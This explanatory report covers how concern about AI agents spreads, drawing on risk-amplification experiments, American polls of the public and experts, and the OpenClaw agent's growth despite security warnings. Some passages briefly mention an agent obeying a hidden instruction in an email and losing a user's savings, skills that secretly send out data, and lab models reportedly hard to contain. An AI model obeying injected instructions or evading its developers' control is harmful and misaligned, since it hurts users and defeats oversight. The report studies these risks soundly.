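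Most of the information disappeared. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and three reached the end, all distorted. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breastfeeding in another. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first position, and 87% was missing by the tenth.

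Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. In the fitted curves, the number of negative statements at the tenth position was about 24% of the number at the first, compared with 11% for positive statements. Speakers also adjusted the message to suit their own opinions. Those who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.25).

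The researchers described the listener's side with a simple equation, in which 0 means not dangerous at all and 1 means extremely dangerous:

new judgment = old judgment + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old judgment)

Someone who starts at 0.40 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.58. She then adjusts the message and passes it on. In computer simulations of this process, a group of worried people made an evenly balanced message alarming as they passed it along, while an unworried group made it reassuring.

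Bad news may not always spread best. The participants were already fairly worried about chemicals, with an average of 0.65, and a less worried group might have passed on more of the reassuring statements. That figure is only approximate, because almost nobody had heard of triclosan and the researchers had asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether dread increases the effect. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. Across the whole experiment, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives.

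Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity grows faster for dreaded hazards. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains and not along the others, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two trends. It is safer to conclude that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall. Participants' own danger ratings rose by about 13 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the two topics.

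The experiment also tested whether balanced information could correct the drift. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also read the original articles. Reading the articles reduced the rate of distortion from 61% to 20%. But in the nuclear chains it did not make the messages significantly less negative, and both branches remained more negative than the first person's message. Jagiello and Hills suggest that people who had read a negative message from a peer looked for facts in the articles that confirmed it. The food additive chains had not become significantly more negative, so there was little to correct.

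With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the articles. The articles also had equal numbers of positive and negative statements, but readers may have remembered the negative ones better because they were more vivid. The nuclear energy articles, for example, set Chernobyl and lumps on children's thyroids against clean electricity and local tax revenue. Participants who already knew more about a topic changed their opinions less, which suggests that information may work better if people receive it before they hear alarming messages.

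Two other experiments show that reassurance can spread too. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, people in a network could signal to each other that a situation was safe or dangerous. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds, once people had some experience. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, which reused the triclosan articles, reports that stressed people amplified the risk less, the reverse of what one might expect if fear drives amplification.

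### Predictions for AI agents

The framework can help predict which messages about AI agents will spread, if one specifies in advance what would count as a failure. It does not predict whether overall concern will rise or fall.

Favourable information about agents should spread widely. Users can show friends a refund or a tidy inbox, Meta pays to advertise Muse, and reports of ten million accounts make agents look normal. Ram and Webler's study of offshore wind farms, described in the 2022 paper, found that benefits can be amplified as well as risks. The paper also describes a study by Carper, which found that stories shared among friends influenced vaccination decisions more than any other factor examined. Users' own good experiences should add to the effect, as the affect heuristic predicts.

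Negative statements lasted longer in the chain experiments, which seems to contradict this prediction. But the participants started with a mixture of opposing views, while a new user may hear many more benefits than dangers. If positive and negative statements about agents faded at the same rates as those about triclosan, a message that began with three benefits for every danger would still contain more benefits at the tenth position in the chain. The prediction would be wrong if people who saw more demonstrations and advertisements were no more likely to want an agent than similar people who saw fewer. For a fair test, a company would need to choose at random who sees them, because advertisers normally target people who are already interested.

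Technical advisories are unlikely to spread widely because they often describe a harm that has not happened yet, in terms that most users do not know. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, calling OpenClaw "the operating system for personal AI". The security firm Snyk warned that letting OpenClaw run commands on a computer was "one prompt injection away from disaster". Huang's phrase is easier to pass on because Snyk's has to be explained to anyone who has never heard of prompt injection.

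In the triclosan chains, details were most likely to disappear in the first few conversations, while the negative tone lasted longer. People who hear about an advisory second-hand might therefore have a vague idea that agents are risky but not know to remove a certain permission. A survey could test this by asking them what the attack was and how to prevent it. If they answered about as well as people who had read the original, the prediction would be wrong.

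News of a vivid failure with an identifiable victim should spread much further. Suppose a retired teacher lost her savings after her agent obeyed a hidden instruction in an email. The story would be dramatic and short enough to retell accurately, and unlike with radon, there would be someone to blame. It would also have high signal potential because the technology is unfamiliar, so people might lose confidence in other companies' agents too, as with the cheese.

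Chatbots are a partial precedent for AI agents. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) mentions a 17-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Similar cases have led to several wrongful-death lawsuits, and courts now have to consider whether a chatbot's words are protected speech or a regulated product. The paper also describes how online communities can turn isolated failures into a shared account of what is dangerous about AI.

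However, famous cases alone cannot confirm the prediction, because they leave out vivid failures that attracted no attention. Researchers would need to record failures and advisories as they happen, before knowing which will become famous, and then track coverage and discussion of each. If stories about named victims spread no further than advisories about flaws affecting as many users or more, the prediction would be wrong. If the stories spread widely but left people no more worried, the framework would correctly describe how information spreads but not how people respond to it.

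These effects may differ between groups. In the triclosan simulations, the same message became more reassuring among unworried people and more alarming among worried ones. A theft might therefore alarm the general public while enthusiasts tell each other that the victim had chosen the wrong settings. This is plausible, but allowing for different effects in different groups makes the framework harder to refute.

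### Objections and replies

Critics argue that the framework can explain any outcome after the fact, since any rise in concern after an accident can be called amplification by the stations and any fall can be called attenuation. Several of the mechanisms work in both directions. Personal experience, for instance, can alarm people or reassure them.

The researchers had admitted in 1988 that they were not offering a fully developed theory, and that only time would show whether public responses could be predicted. In 2022, Kasperson and colleagues called social amplification "a conceptual framework and not a theory". They replied to critics that a framework can be useful without making predictions, because it organises evidence from different fields and suggests hypotheses to test. This largely concedes the critics' point. Cantor and colleagues found the framework helpful for organising the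 history of the opioid crisis, but not for judging whether society had responded appropriately.

Some evidence suggests that amplification follows a pattern. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, examined physical damage, media coverage and public perceptions, and found that amplification was systematically related to characteristics of the hazards. We would not expect this if "amplification" were only a label for whatever had happened. Still, predicting how the next event will be amplified is harder than finding a pattern in past ones.

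Rayner and Rip raised a different objection, that speaking of amplification assumes a true level of risk, which experts know and the public distorts. The 1988 paper explicitly denied that a "true" risk exists apart from how people think about the world. Yet it began with risks that experts consider minor, and its examples of attenuation depend on experts' estimates. For example, claiming that people worry too little about radon requires some idea of how many people it kills.

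Busby and colleagues proposed studying how groups come to hold views that others contest, without treating the experts' view as correct. This avoids the objection but removes the grounds for saying that anyone underreacted to opioids or radon. The chain experiments suggest another solution, which is to measure how messages change from the original. Jagiello and Hills could show that messages became more negative than the articles without knowing how dangerous nuclear energy is. Researchers could similarly test whether a security warning about AI agents became more or less alarming as people repeated it, but they would need good records of losses to say whether the resulting concern was excessive.

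It can also be unclear whether the media coverage is out of proportion to the risk or the risk itself has increased, a question raised in a commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research organisation. The 2022 paper acknowledges that researchers have put more effort into measuring coverage than into finding out how it changes perceptions. A rise in the number of articles about agents would therefore be poor evidence that users had become more worried.

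The original framework assumed that journalists and acquaintances decided what to pass on, but on social media, ranking algorithms now make many of those choices, often in favour of posts that provoke outrage. Kasperson and colleagues ask whether this amplification is still really social. The question matters for agents because Meta, which sells Muse, also runs Facebook and Instagram, where many people may see both demonstrations of agents and complaints about them.

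### Availability cascades and cultural theory

Other theories make narrower claims about how concern spreads. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein started from the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge something as more likely when examples come easily to mind. When people discuss a danger, examples become easier to recall, so the danger seems more likely and people discuss it more. Kuran and Sunstein called this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade. Activists or companies may start one deliberately.

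Reputation can strengthen a cascade, because people sometimes repeat a popular opinion to win approval or avoid criticism. An employee might praise the agent her company has introduced but privately refuse to connect her own email to it. This part of the theory is fairly easy to test by comparing what people say in public with what they say in an anonymous survey. Kuran and Sunstein worried mainly about cascades that push governments into poor regulation, and they favoured protecting regulators from sudden public pressure. Kasperson and colleagues are more willing to treat public concern as information about harms that technical analysis leaves out.

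Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's cultural theory of risk puts more weight on group membership than on the number of people talking about a risk. *Cultural Theory and Risk* attributes a person's views to the kinds of groups she belongs to and how strongly she feels bonded to them. People who value self-reliance might consider the risks of an agent their own business and see regulation as the greater threat. People who distrust large companies might see the same agent as another way for those companies to gain power over them. Researchers need to measure someone's culture separately from her opinion of the risk, because inferring the culture from the opinion makes the explanation circular.

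An experiment could compare cascade theory with cultural theory. Researchers would give all participants the same report of a theft through an AI agent, then randomly vary how many other readers appeared worried and whether those readers belonged to the participant's social group. If the number of worried readers mattered most, the result would support cascade theory. If participants responded mainly to worry within their own group, cultural theory would explain the result better.

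## Surveys of the public and of experts

In 2026 American pollsters found widespread worry about AI, though Americans were using it more every year. Few of the pollsters asked about anything like an agent with access to an inbox. AI researchers have been much more optimistic than the public when asked the same questions, but other experts are more pessimistic than the public on several topics.

### Opinions of AI in general

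*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 American adults that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, ran from February 17 to 23. Forty-nine percent said they used a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 24% said they used one every day. The figure for 2024 was 33%, but the question then was whether people had ever used one.

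Of the same people, 40% thought AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be negative, 16% thought it would be positive, and 31% expected equal amounts of both. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, where 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one. An earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, described in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, showed a similar split, with 62% expecting AI to have a major impact on workers but only 28% expecting a major impact on themselves.

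Psychometric theory might explain this difference, because people have more control over their own use of AI than over its effects on the country. But people also tend to think that misfortunes of all kinds are more likely to happen to others, so the difference may have little to do with control.

In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that concern rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and has barely moved since. Over the next three years, the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled.

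| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults said so in a poll conducted from September 24 to 28 by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago. A quarter considered the pace about right and 8% too slow. Pew had found nearly the same share, 63%, in February, but it also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. Only 2% said "too slowly". The polling firm YouGov (2026) got 71% for "too fast" in early May. Differences between the questions may account for the whole increase from Pew's 63% to YouGov's 71%.

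Wording matters even more when pollsters ask about catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30 after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of this at 1 in 100 could sensibly be very concerned, so the figure does not show how likely people think it is. A poll reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) asked about likelihood instead. Of 3,008 registered voters questioned in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

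Only 6% of those voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so Jain concludes that they don't care about it. But they might care and still doubt that voting would help. In Pew's February survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

### Questions closer to agents

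Few people seem to have agents in mind when they answer questions about "AI". In its February survey, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked people to name the first type of AI they thought of. Twenty-nine percent mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, or at most about 25 of the 5,119 respondents.

Muse came out almost seven months later, so more people might mention agents now. People may also consider other kinds of AI once they are asked detailed questions. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the general polls as opinions about a product that few participants had thought of.

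Quinnipiac did ask about agents by name. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of people chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. But an agent that harms humanity is very different from one that signs its user up with the wrong internet provider, so these answers are better evidence about the fear of AI in society than about attitudes to personal agents.

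The most relevant questions come from YouGov, which surveyed 1,126 adult citizens from June 26 to 29. It asked whether they would let AI do various tasks without human review or oversight. Twenty-eight percent would definitely or probably let AI handle their phone calls and messages and reply for them, and the same share would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase. No other task on the general list was more popular. Sixty-five percent would definitely not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on, and 57% would definitely not let it drive their family on a motorway.

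This roughly fits the psychometric prediction that people would see running errands as less dangerous than tasks that could kill someone. However, majorities also firmly refused to let AI represent them in a legal dispute or decide whether an employer hires them, and neither is likely to be fatal. Even for messages and purchases, only a minority would let AI act alone.

YouGov's question also described more independence than many agents have. OpenAI's Dots, for example, need the user's approval for purchases in the United States, so more people might accept a Dot than would accept an agent that never asks. A survey for the payments company Visa, which the trade magazine Chain Store Age describes, separated the stages of a purchase:

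- 58% of American consumers were comfortable with agents comparing prices
- 55% were comfortable with agents applying discounts
- 38% were comfortable with agents completing a purchase
- 27% were comfortable with agents spending money on their own without limits

Most consumers were also hesitant about shopping agents in a smaller survey of 1,000 Americans, which YouGov ran with Visa. Six in ten would not let AI spend any amount without their approval. People trusted agents backed by banks (36%) or payment networks (35%) more than independent ones (28%). Visa has an interest in the subject because it makes money when people pay by card. The finding on trust favors payment networks, but the reluctance to let AI spend without approval does not help promote shopping agents.

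People make a similar distinction between other tasks. According to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, Americans are comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it doing their taxes or handling their finances. Proofreading mistakes are usually easy to see and correct, whereas a financial mistake may lose them money before anyone notices.

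Resistance is stronger when AI makes decisions about people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults conducted between July 5 and August 1. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to a medical procedure. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would not allow AI any role. More people accepted AI as an assistant, and 34% would let it help with hiring and 26% with parole.

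In YouGov's survey, 25% would definitely or probably let AI decide whether to approve them for a mortgage or loan without human oversight, compared with fewer than 10% in the Rutgers survey. One likely reason is that the Rutgers survey offered a middle option, in which AI helps but a person decides. Some people who told YouGov they would "probably" let AI decide may have preferred that option if they had been offered it. Similarly, a survey that asks only whether people would let an agent send email could miss those who want it to write drafts for them to send.

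### Heavy users and non-users

People who use AI more often are much more willing to delegate tasks to it. YouGov found that 52% of people who use AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never use it. Among parents, 71% of daily users would let AI monitor their child's phone and messages and alert them to problems, compared with 17% of those who never use it.

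One possible explanation is that people come to trust AI after it has worked well for them, as we would expect from the affect heuristic. Another is that people who already trust AI are more likely to use it daily. YouGov surveyed each person only once, so its results cannot distinguish between the two. Pollsters could do so by surveying the same people before and after they start using an agent, and comparing them with similar people who do not start.

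The Rutgers results give little support to the idea that daily users have learned that AI is safer than others think. The researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for all adults, and guessing on every statement would produce about 50%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge.

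General knowledge of AI differs from knowledge of a particular product, though. A person who has used an agent for months may know a lot about which errands it gets wrong and still fail a quiz on how language models learn. She could have both kinds of knowledge and still know little about prompt injection.

Heavy users appear much more willing to delegate tasks but hardly less worried about AI. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about it, compared with half of all adults.

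### The same questions for experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center in 2024. Pew recruited experts who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences. Of the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm, and a third were unsure.

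Some of this gap may not reflect any disagreement about AI. People who study or build AI have good reason to expect its growth to help their careers. An illustrator or a call-centre worker could agree that it will help theirs and still expect it to damage her own.

Seventy-three percent of the experts thought AI would have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. This 50-point difference is too large to be due to chance. The two groups also differed widely on the economy, medical care, education and art, though both doubted that AI would be good for news and elections.

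The share of the public who are more concerned than excited was 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026, so the public's answers have probably changed little. We can be less sure that the experts' views have held steady, because AI systems have become far more capable in those two years and the experts answered before consumer agents were on sale.

A German study asked about AI in more detail, using the psychometric paradigm. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts on 71 short scenarios. An academic journal published a later version as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The scenarios ranged from the ordinary to the speculative, such as AI that "creates many jobs", "acts according to moral concepts" or "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for:

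- how likely it was to happen within ten years
- how risky it would be for the participant personally
- how harmful it would be for society
- how useful it would be
- how positive or negative it would be overall, which the researchers call its value

Overall, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky, more useful and more positive than the public did. The groups agreed on some topics, including AI that makes medical diagnoses and criminals' use of AI, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper. They disagreed about AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions.

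Brauner and colleagues left social risk out of their analysis because its ratings were so strongly correlated with those of personal risk in both groups. People can still keep personal and social dangers apart, since the correlation shows only that scenarios rated riskier for individuals also tended to be rated riskier for society. If everybody rated the danger to society exactly two points higher than the danger to themselves, the correlation would be perfect.

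### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues used regression to find out how the ratings of risk and benefit relate to overall value. In its simplest form, the method fits an equation like this one:

value = constant + b × benefit − r × risk

Regression finds the three unknown numbers that bring the equation's predictions as close as possible to the values people gave. The weight *b* is how much the overall judgment improves when perceived benefit rises by one point and perceived risk stays the same. The weight *r* is how much the judgment worsens when perceived risk rises by one point and perceived benefit stays the same.

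In the 2024 version, both groups gave more weight to benefit than to risk, which is surprising if one thinks of the public as mainly fearful. The public's weight for risk was about half its weight for benefit, and the experts' was about a third. If a scenario's perceived risk rose by three points, the public would need to see about 1.5 points more benefit to judge it as favourably as before, and the experts about one point more.

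The two groups can disagree about a scenario because they rate its risks and benefits differently or weigh them differently. The table below shows how the calculation works, using AI that decides legal cases as an example. The ratings are invented, and only the relative weights come from the study. To keep the numbers simple, the example sets *b* to 1 for everyone and omits the constant.

| | Risk | Benefit | Weight of risk | Score |
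|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5 | 3 | 1/2 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 |
| Experts | 4 | 4 | 1/3 | 4 − 1.3 = 2.7 |
| Experts, using the public's weight | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 4 − 2 = 2.0 |

The experts' score is 2.2 points higher than the public's. It would still be 1.5 points higher if experts weighed risk as heavily as the public does, so in this example about 70% of the gap comes from the ratings and 30% from the weights. Better evidence about how often an AI judge makes mistakes could narrow the difference in ratings. It would have less effect on the difference in weights, which depends on how much risk each group will accept for a given benefit.

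This interpretation assumes that people judge risk and benefit first and then combine them. If they start from an overall feeling, as the affect heuristic suggests, the equation describes how closely the ratings correlate, not how people reached a decision. The weights also describe each group as a whole, and two members of the public might weigh risk very differently, as Sjöberg's criticism of the psychometric studies suggests.

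The small number of experts makes the results for single scenarios uncertain. The 119 experts rated 15 scenarios each, so a typical scenario received about 25 expert ratings, compared with about 235 from the public. If the standard deviation of the experts' ratings were 1.5 points, their average for one scenario would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The overall pattern across 71 scenarios is much more reliable than the exact gap on legal cases.

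It is unclear whether people would share the experts' optimism if they knew as much, and Brauner and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Novozhilova and colleagues (2024) found that people who were more competent with technology and more familiar with AI trusted it more. But Lee and colleagues (2024) found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see greater risks in AI. People who are optimistic about AI may also be more likely to choose a career in it, in which case some of the experts' optimism came before their expertise.

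### More pessimistic experts

Other experts are more worried than the public. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked technology experts and the general public how AI would affect various parts of life. The table shows the percentage of each group who expected the effects to be more negative than positive, for the seven topics that were top concerns for both.

| Topic | Technology experts | Public |
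|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 79% | 66% |
| Wealth inequality | 70% | 37% |
| Politics and elections | 67% | 51% |
| Basic human rights | 54% | 41% |
| Civility in society | 52% | 40% |
| Relationships with others | 46% | 46% |
| Employment opportunities | 43% | 55% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the public on five of the seven topics, and by an average of about 11 points across all seven. They were more optimistic only about employment, a topic on which Pew's experts were also more optimistic. A survey of the same people would therefore have found experts less worried than the public if it had asked only about jobs, and more worried if it had asked only about inequality.

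Privacy is the topic closest to the dangers of connecting an agent to an inbox. The experts were more worried about it than the public, but two-thirds of the public were worried too. In Pew's February survey, 71% of adults expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected their information to become more secure. The public has noticed the problem, even if few people know how someone could attack an agent.

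In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

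The employees' views deserve attention because they have seen tests that outsiders have not. However, Axios did not survey a representative sample, so "many" could mean a large share of the staff or a small one. The people most willing to talk to a journalist may also be the most worried. Their fears concern models that the companies have not released, so the same employees might still be comfortable letting an older model sort their email.

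Security specialists who warn against agents present a similar problem. Hed Kovetz's refusal to connect an agent to his email shows that an informed person can hold this view, but not how common it is in his profession. Many security specialists also work for firms that sell protection against attacks, so they or their employers may gain from stressing the danger. A fair survey would choose specialists at random and ask whether they use agents themselves and what access they give them.

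The choice of experts can determine whether a survey finds them more or less alarmed than the public. In Pew's comparison, 15% of AI experts and 43% of the public expected AI to harm them personally. Suppose 60% of security specialists would give the same answer, a figure invented for this example. In a panel with nine AI experts for every security specialist, about 20% would expect harm, well below the public's share. With one AI expert for every four security specialists, the figure would be 51%, and the panel would appear more alarmed than the public.

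A researcher comparing experts with the public on agents should first decide which kind of expertise the question requires. Security specialists are the obvious choice for explaining how an attack through email works, while economists know more about the effect on wages. No profession has special authority on whether a refund is worth the risk to a user's bank account, because the answer depends partly on what the user values.

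### Who answers, and what they do

The polls differ in how they find participants. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, while YouGov surveys people who have volunteered to take online surveys. The Rutgers team also used a non-random online sample, and adjusted it to match the population's age, education, internet use and other characteristics. Adjustment helps only with the characteristics that researchers measure. If people who enjoy online surveys are also keener on new technology, a sample can have the right proportion of 60-year-olds and still overstate how keen 60-year-olds are on new technology.

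This may help explain why 72% of adults in the Rutgers survey had used at least one major AI tool, while only 49% in Pew's said they used a chatbot. The surveys also took place about five months apart and asked different questions, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the samples. A margin of error doesn't help, because it covers chance differences between samples (3.8 points in YouGov's case) but not differences between volunteers and everyone else.

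Experts are harder to survey representatively because no complete list of them exists. Researchers can invite people who have published conference papers, but this leaves out those who build AI systems and never publish. Those who reply may also hold stronger opinions than those who ignore the invitation. These problems could easily produce a ten-point gap, but they are much less likely to account for the 50-point gap on jobs.

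Even a perfect survey of attitudes toward AI would be a poor guide to who uses it. Young adults are the clearest case, since they are the age group most worried about AI's effect on society but also among the most likely to use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

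Many people must therefore use AI while expecting it to harm them in some way. In Pew's February survey, 71% of adults thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 49% used chatbots. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of adults, or about two in five chatbot users, must be in both groups. The true proportion could be much higher.

Among people who did not use chatbots, 54% said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason, and 60% said lack of interest was. These answers do not prove that better privacy would persuade them to use chatbots, because people may give a respectable reason for a choice they made out of habit.

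Muse's users may not be worried about AI. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the 9% who are more excited than concerned amount to roughly 24 million people, and Muse's ten million accounts could all belong to them. Similarly, Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but the 24% with at least some trust would number about 65 million, which leaves an AI company millions of potential customers.

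## Field evidence from OpenClaw: adoption under expert warnings

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, offers evidence of what people did while experts were warning them, whereas surveys show what people say they would let an agent do. It became famous in early 2026, about seven months before Meta released Muse, and security specialists objected almost immediately. There is good evidence about the warnings and about what users discussed, but much less about how many people used the software.

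### From hobby project to craze

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wanted an easy way to send instructions from his phone to the AI coding agents on his computer. He published a tool for this on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. By January it was called Clawdbot, but Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, made a trademark complaint. He changed the name to Moltbot on January 27 and to OpenClaw three days later. Users write to the agent through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. It can open their files, run programs, browse the web and install add-ons, called skills, that other people have written.

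Summify's *Peter Steinberger*, a summary of Steinberger's talk about OpenClaw's first eight months, describes how interest in the project began. At first, hardly anyone on Twitter seemed to see the point. Around New Year's Eve, he put his agent on Discord, a group chat service, where people could watch it work and try to hack it. He shut it down after a long night, but it restarted automatically, and he woke to hundreds of messages. He panicked, although the agent had done no damage. Reporters soon began to pursue him.

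In late January an entrepreneur launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which brought OpenClaw still more attention. Steinberger announced on February 14 that he was joining OpenAI and would leave the software to a non-profit foundation. In August, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the website where programmers share code.

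### The warnings

The security firm Snyk warned about prompt injection in January, while OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot. On January 28 the technology company Cisco reported that a skill it had tested sent data out without the user's knowledge. Two days later one of OpenClaw's maintainers, known as Shadow, wrote that the software was "far too dangerous" for anyone who did not know how to run a command line. In February Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared it to a virus.

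*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes the official warnings that followed. In March the journalist Brian Krebs reported that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet and leaking their owners' access keys. China's national computer emergency centre issued an alert. Six government agencies, including America's National Security Agency, later urged care in adopting AI agents of any kind. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), academics at Queen's University in Canada, reviewed the software in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* and concluded that its problems were major barriers to trustworthy use. Warnings continued on November 11, when Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, called the software very useful but a major security challenge.

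Estimates of how many OpenClaw skills are malicious vary widely. According to MindStudio, an AI software company, early press reports put the share at 20%, while Steinberger's team later put it at about 0.3% of 67,000. Some of the disagreement may come from the scanning tools. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw* describes an analysis of 67,453 skills with three scanners. Of the skills flagged as malicious, over 80% were flagged by only one scanner and just 0.69% by all three. Counting every flagged skill therefore gives a far higher total than counting only those on which the scanners agree.

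According to AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026), Steinberger has argued that security reports need to be judged in context. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, which presents the project's side, counts 1,142 security reports, 99 of them rated critical. It dismisses most as "slop", meaning false alarms generated with AI tools, and accuses the media and universities of fearmongering. But it accepts that some dangers are real, such as fake downloads linked to North Korea.

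According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an outside audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical, and the project has repaired those that needed action. This suggests that many of the "critical" ratings were exaggerated, but also that the software still had real weaknesses after months of scrutiny. The audit was part of an OpenAI programme, and OpenAI employs Steinberger. Fixing flaws in the code does not remove the danger of prompt injection.

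### Stars and downloads

The most common measure of OpenClaw's popularity is its number of GitHub stars. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, reported 114,000 when the project was two months old. The count was 200,000 around the time Steinberger joined OpenAI, according to TechCentral.ie, and 247,000 on March 2, according to *OpenClaw Rise and Fall*. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 370,000 on August 13, and ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026) reported more than 390,000 in early October.

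| Date in 2026 | GitHub stars | Events around or before this date |
|---|---|---|
| About January 30 | 114,000 | Warnings from Snyk, Cisco and a maintainer |
| Mid-February | 200,000 | Steinberger's move to OpenAI |
| March 2 | 247,000 | Nadella's comparison with a virus |
| August 13 | Over 370,000 | Krebs's investigation and official warnings |
| October 2 | Over 390,000 | Version 2.0 and the outside audit |

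A GitHub star works like a bookmark. Anyone with a free account can add one in a second without installing the software. Few people remove their stars later, so the total would keep rising even if most users stopped using OpenClaw. The total also leaves out people who install OpenClaw without a GitHub account, who are probably less technical than account holders.

OpenClaw gained about 4,300 stars a day in February, about 750 a day between March and mid-August, and about 400 a day after that. This slowdown doesn't show that the warnings worked, because crazes usually fade even when nobody warns against them, and OpenClaw also became more expensive to run. Many users had connected it to Claude through a $200-a-month flat-rate subscription. Anthropic stopped allowing this on April 4, according to *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* reports estimates that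 the same usage would have cost more than five times as much at Anthropic's normal prices.

Continued growth is equally weak evidence that people ignored the warnings. If five million people considered installing OpenClaw and the warnings put off nine in ten of them, half a million would still have installed it, and the total would have risen every month. To measure the effect of the warnings, researchers would need a similar group of people who had not heard them, and these figures don't include one.

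Downloads are closer to actual use, but the figures are hard to reconcile. TechCentral.ie gave an estimate of 2.3 million for one month early in the year. Machine Heart's *Can OpenClaw’s Hype Survive After Downloads Halve and Daily Updates Spark Backlash?* reported in the spring that downloads had fallen to about half their peak. Steinberger said in his talk that weekly downloads had ranged from a low of 835,000 to a peak of 4.7 million. Without dates for those two weeks, readers cannot tell whether they came before or after the warnings.

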